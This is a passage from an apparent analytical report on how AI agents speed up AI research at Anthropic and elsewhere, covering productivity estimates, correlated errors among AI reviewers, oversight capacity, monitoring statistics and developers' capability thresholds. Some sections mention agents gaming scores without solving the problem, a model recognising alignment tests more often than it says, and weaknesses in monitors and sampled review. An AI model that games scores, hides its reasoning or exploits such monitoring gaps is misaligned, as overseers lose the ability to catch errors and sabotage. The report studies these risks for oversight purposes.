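The law is more useful for checking the superhuman coder, which can't do the whole job. If it only made coding a hundred times faster, coding would have to make up 81% of the work for research to go five times faster. If coding made up half, research would go only twice as fast. The fivefold figure therefore relies on the agents also helping with other work, or on researchers reorganising their work around faster coding. Both happen in the story, where agents design and run experiments before the superhuman coder arrives.

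People also disagree about how long humans would stay involved once AI could replace them. In an online discussion of the scenario, one participant guessed that AI research would go from 99% automatable to actually automated in about one day. Another called this wildly optimistic and argued that no business changes that fast. They said employment law alone would cause a delay of around six months, and that, judging by past technological revolutions, the delay would be closer to a decade. They gave the example of the legal work involved in buying a house, where computers already update the land register and the bank balances and current AI could do much of the document checking, but law firms haven't replaced all their staff.

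Others answered that the claim was about AI research, where most of the work would already be automated by the time the figure reached 99%. This seems right but incomplete. An AI company already has the agents, the permissions and staff who are used to working with agents, while a law firm would be starting from scratch. Employment law also matters little, since a company can stop relying on its researchers while continuing to pay them.

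One day still seems far too short. Anthropic's trouble with code review shows that even a company full of AI enthusiasts can have a human step that lags behind the rest. The last 1% may also be the hardest work to check, and if so, a careful company would want to try AI on it for more than a day.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The figure had been flat for four years before it began rising in 2025. Anthropic says the true gain in productivity is almost certainly smaller, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

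Amdahl's law makes the eightfold increase in code look odd. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and projects still need code and other work in the same proportions. Even if coding became instant, researchers could complete at most twice as many projects, and so produce at most twice as much code. Since they produced eight times as much, either the proportions have changed or much of the new code is worth very little.

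Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, thinks the proportions have changed. His model comes from economics and is more forgiving than Amdahl's law, because extra code always helps a bit even if nothing else increases. If *C* is the amount of code, *N* the amount of all other work, and *β* the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, then

research output = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1−*β*)

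If coding takes up half the time, and the amount of code grows eightfold while the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Kwa then varied how easily code can substitute for other work, and the estimate barely changed. Overall output rises a little less than threefold whether code is a poor substitute or a good one. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would shift their time away from coding, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. In one such case, they code 23 times as fast and spend only 17% of their time on it, which leaves far more time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same eightfold increase.

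This reasoning assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, which is the weakest part of the model. Kwa acknowledges that people may write code with AI because it is fun, and that they generate many things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. AI may also use more lines for the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many, a rough figure from an earlier METR trial, the eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold. A version of his model in which AI helps less with important code then gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1.

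Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but some of his colleagues disagree. It is easy to get a lower number. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is 2.7-fold, and the first formula gives 1.6. Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the gain would be 3.2.

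### Why people misjudge their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

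METR's trials give good reason for caution. In early 2025, METR gave experienced open-source developers tasks from their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. In a later survey of AI use, METR (2026) notes that surveys have generally shown larger productivity gains than experiments.

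A second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, had the opposite problem. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result clearly rules out no effect. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30–50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial missed much of the work on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the measured time savings are probably too low.

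Developers overestimated AI's help in the first trial, and the second trial probably underestimated it. We can't infer much from either trial about Anthropic's staff in 2026, who have better models and far more practice with them. In its November pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, METR avoided the problem of participants unwilling to work without AI by letting everyone use it and assigning the model at random. But that design can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

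### What a fourfold gain would mean

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research works out what would follow if the poll's median were correct. It interprets "four times" strictly, to mean that AI would have to be as useful as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings at four times the normal speed. It then estimates the effect on AI progress in two steps.

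Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't increase. If progress in algorithms grows with labour to the power of 0.55, then labour that is four times as fast gives

4^0.55 ≈ 2.1

times the progress. Better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest. Overall progress would therefore be

⅔ × 2.1 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

times as fast. The exponent is a guess, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Those values would give overall speed-ups of 1.3 and 2.1.

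The author guessed that the true gain was about 1.55 and considered the fourfold gain very unlikely. If the fourfold gain were real, the author would expect AI to automate coding fully in about 1.3 years instead of four. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly puts the speed-up in engineering at 1.6 and in overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2.

Some of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "more productive." Someone might need four times as long to do last week's work without AI, but without AI they would have chosen different work. Anthropic's question avoided some of this problem by asking about projects that people would have pursued regardless. Being four times as productive could also mean having four times as many colleagues, which Redwood Research considers much less useful than working four times as fast.

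Anthropic also estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's formula puts the required gain at about fivefold, which would mean Anthropic was close to doubling its pace.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published evidence on this question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR started from how fast Anthropic's models improve, so it did not have to guess what an hour of a researcher's time is worth.

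METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not use those models themselves. METR took no payment but got free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data.

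The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Progress that took a year at the earlier rate would take about six months at the later one.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies, and that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper. However, the scores of unreleased models made it seem more likely that the faster pace would last, since the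 public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump.

Most of the METR team concluded from this and from evidence they could not publish that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It is unclear how far this extends to messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. By October 2026, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast. But the 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

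Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is believable, since a list of what speeds up research would be useful to a competitor, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

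METR disclosed two reasons why that judgement might not be fully independent. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Neither seems a strong reason to think METR exaggerated the speed-up.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. That analysis would have been the best available evidence on whether the remaining human tasks are about to seriously slow AI research.

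### From doubled progress back to people

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, ran the calculation in the other direction, from the speed of progress to the speed of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast, and if they account for half, 3 times as fast.

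Labour is only one input to better algorithms. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra estimates that labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9. She then raises this estimate to about 10, because a laboratory that progresses faster also uses up the easy ideas faster and needs still more labour to keep up the same pace.

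This is close to the average estimate in informal Slack polls in October, when Anthropic's staff said the best internal model sped them up about twelvefold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the match may be luck, since developers have badly misjudged their own speed before. The calculation is also sensitive to its starting point. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, Redwood Research's formula converts the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, into labour gains of about 1.7 and 9.

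Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Amdahl's law predicts such a gap when much of the process, here the computing, stays at its old speed. The two figures are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier estimate that doubling progress would take a fortyfold gain.

Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which hold that faster labour would hardly help without more computing power. He thinks such limits could still appear later, and finds that version of the argument more plausible anyway. Some algorithmic improvements may also work only in larger models, in which case progress would have to wait for larger training runs, however good the researchers were.

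### Large gains before full autonomy

AI can greatly speed up research without being autonomous. METR found that progress roughly doubled at a company where AI led only about a quarter of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI might substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

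Much of the gain may come from work that people still direct closely. In Anthropic's August figures, Claude led 26% of the work and collaborated on 64%. If, for simplicity, we assume that the work Claude led becomes instant, the collaborative work goes twice as fast, and the remaining 10% doesn't change, a 100-day project would take 42 days, a speed-up of 2.4 times. If the collaborative work went no faster, the project would take 74 days. Neither estimate includes time spent waiting for experiments.

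For research to go ten times as fast, work that stays at its old speed can make up at most a tenth of the original total. For it to go 25 times as fast, the limit is 4%. To reach *AI 2027*'s later multipliers, a company would have to delegate nearly everything, including most of the decisions about which results to believe.

Research can become much faster and still depend on people. If AI does 99% of the work a hundred times as fast, research runs at about fifty times its old speed, but every project still needs one day from a person. If that person spends the day catching results that look right but are wrong, removing them would double the project's speed but could ruin its results.

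## If each task is safe to delegate, is the whole pipeline safe?

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the safety case for delegating one research task relies on a person checking the result, it fails once the laboratory also delegates that check to AI.

A pipeline can also become unsafe even if every check is still done. Error rates that are acceptable for one task add up over many tasks, and a check is much less useful if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the agent that did the work.

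### Ten steps with a 2% error rate

Suppose a project has ten steps and an agent has a 2% chance of making a serious error at each one. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of these errors, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × (1 − *c*))¹⁰

| Who reviews each step | Share of errors caught | Surviving errors per step | Chance that some error survives all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
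| An independent reviewer | 90% | 0.2% | 2% |
| A reviewer with the agent's blind spots | 40% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Nobody | 0% | 2% | 18% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how approving tasks one at a time can mislead. Replacing the independent reviewer with the one that shares the agent's blind spots adds one percentage point of risk at each step, which a manager could reasonably accept. Over the whole project, it makes a surviving error more than five times as likely. Halving the agent's error rate wouldn't make up for the swap, because the chance that some error survives would still be 6%.

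The calculation fits silent errors best. If a bug crashes the training run, somebody will deal with it even if the reviewer missed it, but if a scoring script counts some wrong answers as right, the project can continue with the error unnoticed.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

A laboratory may use the same model to write code, review it and grade the results, so a single misunderstanding could go undetected through all three steps.

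Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. Let *p*₁ be how often the agent is wrong, *p*₂ how often the reviewer would be wrong about the same steps, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. Both are then wrong with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the agent is wrong on 2% of steps and the reviewer on 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.2% of steps, so the reviewer catches 90% of the agent's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.24, both are wrong on 1.2% of steps, and the reviewer catches only 40%. The reviewer's overall error rate is still 10%, but more of its errors fall on steps where the agent is also wrong.

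A correlation of 0.24 is realistic for some tasks. When Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, the errors in the models' text answers had an average correlation of 0.25. But those models were wrong far more than 2% of the time, and the correlation might be different for rare errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, found that models share mistakes even when they come from different companies. It compared over 350 models, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions and a set of job applications that 20 models had rated. In one collection, 71 models had each answered about 14,000 questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had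 picked wrong answers at random. In the other collection, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. They then used one model as a judge, grading the others against its answers. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

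Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that two accurate models will agree a lot anyway. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. A score of 0 means that the models are no more alike than that.

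Researchers had nine models judge other models' written answers to about 8,700 questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model from Meta 67%, although the small Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%).

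Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. This is a correlation across models available by early 2025, so it doesn't prove that greater ability causes more similar mistakes or that the trend has continued.

Adding more AI reviewers may not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With *k* judges and an average correlation *φ* between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

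*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one.

Having another company's model do the review may help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by reading models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. They conclude that a reviewer's accuracy matters more than its family.

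This advice may not hold for very reliable agents. In the example with error rates of 2% and 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would raise the share of errors caught from 14% to 35%. When both models are rarely wrong, they would almost never be wrong together by chance, so nearly all of their joint errors come from the correlation.

A laboratory can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It could ask two reviewers whether method A beat method B, and separately whether method B beat method A. If both reviewers say yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. Checks like this found 30–78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers. They can't find an error if each reviewer's answers are wrong but consistent with each other, for example if both reviewers mix up the two methods.

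All of these studies used short questions or ratings. A reviewer in a laboratory can also run the code or repeat the experiment, which should expose some errors that two models would share when answering short questions. But rerunning an experiment won't reveal that it measures the wrong thing. The token budget in Epoch AI's pilot experiment was too low, and a second run with the same budget would probably have produced the same false finding.

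### Faults that reach the next model

Unlike in most fields, an undetected error in AI research can affect the researcher as well as the result, because the next model will do some of the later work. Suppose a faulty scoring script rewards answers that sound confident but are wrong. A model trained with that script may learn to give such answers, and then write and review the next script. The writer and reviewer would share the same fault, so they would be more likely to make the same mistakes.

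If each new model comes from one ten-step project, the chance that at least one of five successive models contains a surviving error is about 10% with the independent reviewer and 45% with the reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots. A flagship model takes far more than ten steps, so the real risk could be higher. But newer models may make fewer errors and find old ones. Even after finding the bug in the script, the laboratory would have to retrain or otherwise correct any model that had already trained on the script's scores.

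Some evidence suggests that similarity also matters in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The students improved more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's, although this relationship was much weaker once the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. A model that learns from a similar model may therefore have less chance to unlearn the errors they share.

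Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that because of the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Having a person on the review team does not meet that standard if there is far more work than people can check.

### Can people keep up with the volume?

The oversight gap is the difference between the checking that AI work needs and the checking it gets. Chan and colleagues also distinguish the checking a company does from the checking it could do, since a company with plenty of capable reviewers may still skip reviews to save time or money.

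Delegation can widen the gap between how much oversight is needed and how much people can provide. Agents produce more code and experiments to check, and if progress speeds up, a single decision can have larger consequences. A company may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may know less about the details. But delegation can also narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it, and better agents may make fewer errors than people did.

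The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic has increased eightfold. If engineers spent the same number of hours reviewing code as before, each line would get an eighth of the time.

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how much text people would have to read in a fully automated laboratory. Ten thousand agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that. An AI system would have to condense every 10,000 pages into one to keep them informed about everything.

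The estimate assumes very fast agents that rarely stop, but people would still fall far behind if the agents wrote a hundredth as much. A better objection is that oversight doesn't require reading everything, just as the head of a human laboratory doesn't read every draft and message. Chan and colleagues compare AI research tools to high-level programming languages, which let people write complex software without checking each machine instruction. People can skip those checks because the software that translates their code is extremely reliable and its task is exactly specified. Research agents don't yet come close to meeting either condition, so people need to choose carefully what to read and can't rely entirely on summaries written by the same model that did the research.

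People also become less careful when they rarely find anything wrong. Lermen notes that researchers have documented this with other kinds of automation, and expects it to be worse in AI research because the work is hard to spot-check. Good AI review could add to the problem. In the ten-step example, only one step in 500 still contains an error after the independent review. A person who then checked 20 steps a day would find an error about once every five weeks, even if they never missed one.

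Few experiments seem to have directly tested how well people check AI-written research. In the trial that Pistillo and colleagues describe, people mostly chose the option their agent secretly favoured, but they were making choices rather than looking for mistakes. Human review worked much better in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, where reviewers who had spent months on the same question rejected both of the agents' papers. That is encouraging about expert review, but a laboratory could hardly find such a reviewer for every result.

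People may at least make more varied mistakes than models. On Kohli's measure of independent votes, the human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison may favor people, because Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. Some of the models' shared "errors" could be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

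### Anthropic's monitoring figures

In August 2026, Anthropic ran about 30,000 agents and used AI systems to do most of the monitoring. One system checks actions before agents carry them out and can block them. According to IT之家, agents made more than a billion decisions that month and the system blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. Another system examines what agents have already done. It flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of the most serious go to people.

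People therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. They can read 50 a week properly, so this could be a sensible use of their time if the AI ranks the transcripts well. But if even 1% of the flagged transcripts contained a serious problem, that would be 1,000 a week, and people would see at most 50 of them.

We can't judge how safe the agents are from the low rate of blocked actions. Anthropic's system blocked about 21,000 actions in August. That would be nearly all the dangerous actions if agents attempted 22,000, but only about one in ten if they attempted 200,000. Many of the blocked actions could also have been harmless. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would need to know how often the system catches dangerous actions in controlled tests, and how often it blocks safe ones.

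People could also read a random sample of the transcripts that no system had flagged. If they read 3,000 and found no serious problems, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 had a problem they would recognise. To show that problems were rarer than one in 47,000, they would have to read about 141,000. Random checks can therefore show that a monitor isn't missing many problems, but they are a poor way to rule out rare disasters.

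These figures are also weak evidence about errors in the research itself. An agent that draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment may never attempt a dangerous action, so there would be nothing to block. A laboratory could have excellent monitoring of this kind and still put a method that doesn't work into its next model.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. In this case, Anthropic released figures on how much its systems flag, but outsiders would learn more from figures on how much they miss.

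### What AI reviewers and full logs can add

AI reviewers can catch errors that people miss. In Anthropic's retrospective test, its automated reviewer found bugs in code written by engineers whom Anthropic ranks among the world's best at building such systems.

However, in that test Claude was finding mistakes that Anthropic attributes to people. Claude now writes most of the company's code, so the reviewer increasingly checks the work of a similar model and may catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Anthropic could check this by repeating the test on bugs in code that Claude wrote.

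Adding an AI reviewer is easier to justify than replacing a human reviewer with one. Suppose that in the ten-step project a person catches 60% of errors and the AI reviewer catches 40%. The chance that some error survives is 11% with only the AI reviewer and 8% with only the person. If both review every step and they miss errors independently, the chance falls to 5%. The AI reviewer is therefore worth having even though it is weaker, as long as the person doesn't check less carefully because of it.

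Agents' work is also easier to record than people's. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs, including written reasoning, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. If the invented laboratory discovered its scoring bug in January, it could search the logs for every experiment that had used the script and rerun those experiments. It would have much more trouble reconstructing what a researcher had concluded from the same results in a conversation.

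A laboratory can also use its logs to measure how well reviewers catch errors. It can give old transcripts with known errors to people and to various models, and count how many errors each finds. It could then replace the invented 90% and 40% with measured figures, and see whether two reviewers miss the same errors.

A complete log is useful only if its reader knows what to look for. Written reasoning may also become less useful because, as Lermen notes, models don't always write down the reasoning they rely on, and some researchers are developing models that reason in a form people can't read. A company that relies on written reasoning for oversight would have to treat a switch to unreadable reasoning as a loss of safety, even if it made the model faster.

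### Research that is easier to score

Checks can improve as agents do, but perhaps not as quickly. Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research (making AI better at tasks) much more than alignment research. An agent can improve quickly when every attempt gets a clear score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. No comparable score exists for whether a model is honest or would accept correction, and people still disagree about how to define some of these qualities.

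Even a good alignment test can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned that it might be being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but its internal activity suggested that it recognised the test in 29% of them.

This matters for the oversight gap because reliable AI reviewers come from alignment research. If capability research went three times as fast and alignment research only one and a half times as fast, a year would bring three years' worth of new abilities to oversee but only eighteen months' worth of better oversight methods.

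Lermen overstates one difference by claiming that a model can't fake high performance on capability tests. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Not all alignment research is hard to score, either. Claude Sonnet 5 made good progress on ten alignment failures, all of which had public benchmarks. Whether a problem has a good test may matter more than which field it belongs to. If so, agents could do a lot of useful safety work while making little progress on problems nobody knows how to measure.

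Safety research at Anthropic got a larger share of the computing power for AI-led work than of the total, so it doesn't seem to be falling behind as work is delegated to AI. IT之家 adds that Anthropic considers both shares conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities. But the figures don't separate safety problems that have a benchmark from those that don't, so they don't show whether Lermen is right about the harder ones.

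## Would AI developers' own thresholds catch a gradual handover?

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability or effect at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds for AI research. A threshold could prompt someone senior to consider the pipeline as a whole, which nothing did in the invented laboratory with the six approvals. Whether this happens in time depends on what the threshold measures. Some thresholds concern what a model can do, some how fast the company is progressing, and some how the company uses AI. A gradual handover affects these at different times.

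### What the thresholds measure

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to fully replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The other is a test of speed. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest the company has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automation rather than hiring or extra computing power, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

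Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, two such years of progress would happen in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which would take three years at the original pace.

The same policy also has a threshold based on how AI systems are used. It covers systems that a company relies on heavily and gives wide access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where such systems could influence the training and testing of their successors. Separately, any model that Anthropic deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research"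 must appear in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached "High" if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reached "Critical" if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it let OpenAI produce new generations of models at five times the 2024 rate for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a comparable cost. Later versions may differ.

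| Test | What it measures | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI could replace all research staff | Ability | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, externally reviewed risk reports |
| Anthropic: AI doubles the pace of progress | Speed | The same |
| Anthropic: heavy reliance on AI capable of sabotage | Use, with some ability | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in its risk reports |
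| OpenAI (2025): High | Ability | Strengthen security |
| OpenAI (2025): Critical | Ability or speed | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (2025): acceleration | Speed | Strengthen security |
| Google DeepMind (2025): automation | Ability | Strengthen security further |

Some AI companies have described the danger in ways that fit a gradual handover poorly, since a handover can happen without a sudden jump in capabilities and while everyone uses the models as intended. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI warned of a "concentrated burst of capability gains", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Clymer and colleagues quote Google DeepMind describing the risk in 2025 as "misuse" of models that can speed up AI progress.

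### How Anthropic changed its wording

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, had stricter consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of AI capabilities.

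The lower level soon became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the company rewrote the whole policy, and the July version does not include the entry-level test. The test of heavy reliance now covers the danger that Anthropic had associated with that level, sabotage by AI working inside the company.

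An entry-level researcher is an awkward benchmark because the job changes as AI improves. Suppose new hires wrote code in 2024 and manage agents in 2026. AI might do everything the 2024 hire did and still be unable to do the 2026 hire's job, so a company could say every year that AI can't replace a new employee. OpenAI avoided some of this problem by comparing its researchers with their 2024 baseline.

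The rewrite also weakened the commitment to pause. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified the test of speed. The February version had referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant the rate of progress, which fits the original wording better. The choice of reading greatly affects when the threshold is met. The median respondent in the March poll reported a fourfold gain in productivity, so Anthropic might already have met the threshold if it referred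 to productivity, but the company estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take about a fortyfold gain.

The July revision considered a case in which AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors make progress harder, so the overall pace stays the same or falls. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. It wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and there may be no reason to expect acceleration if other factors keep offsetting AI's help. Anthropic also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

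### A handover with no sudden jump

Imagine a laboratory that puts a new model to work every two months, each making its researchers 15% more productive than the last one did. Redwood Research's formula converts a productivity gain *u* into a pace of progress:

pace = ⅔ × *u*^0.55 + ⅓

| Month | Productivity compared with no AI | Pace of progress | Which test the laboratory meets |
|---|---|---|---|
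| 10 | 2.0 | 1.3 | OpenAI's High level, if an assistant adds as much as the researcher does |
| 24 | 5.4 | 2.0 | Anthropic's test of speed |
| 30 | 8.1 | 2.4 | Anthropic's test of speed, if the laboratory waits for a 12-month average to reach 2 |
| 52 | 38 | 5.3 | The pace for OpenAI's Critical level, which must then last several months |

No model in this example speeds up progress by more than 8% over the previous one, so a reviewer who compared each model only with its predecessor would never see anything alarming. Comparing each year with the year before wouldn't help either, because the pace never rises by more than about 59% in a year. The laboratory notices the doubling only because it compares its pace with a fixed period before AI helped much.

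That period can be hard to find. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline, and AI was already writing some of the company's code by then. If AI had already sped up progress by 10% in that period, an observed speed-up of 1.9 would really be about 2.1, so a small disagreement about the baseline can decide whether a speed-up near the threshold has crossed it.

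The test of speed can also miss a handover. Suppose the easy ideas run out, so that without AI the laboratory would progress at 40% of its old pace, and AI multiplies that by 2.5. The laboratory is back at its old pace and, under the July wording, hasn't met the threshold, yet AI might be running nearly all the research. A company can also meet the threshold without a handover, if it doubles its pace while people still direct most of the work, as they did at Anthropic in August.

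A test of full replacement fits de facto autonomy more closely, but probably gives a late warning. A laboratory where AI could do 99 of 100 researchers' jobs would still not meet Anthropic's version. In a cautious laboratory, though, AI might be able to replace everyone well before managers let it, and the test could then give useful warning if someone ran it. Running it would be difficult, because no company is likely to stop all its researchers from working just for a test. Tests of separate skills are a poor substitute and are becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

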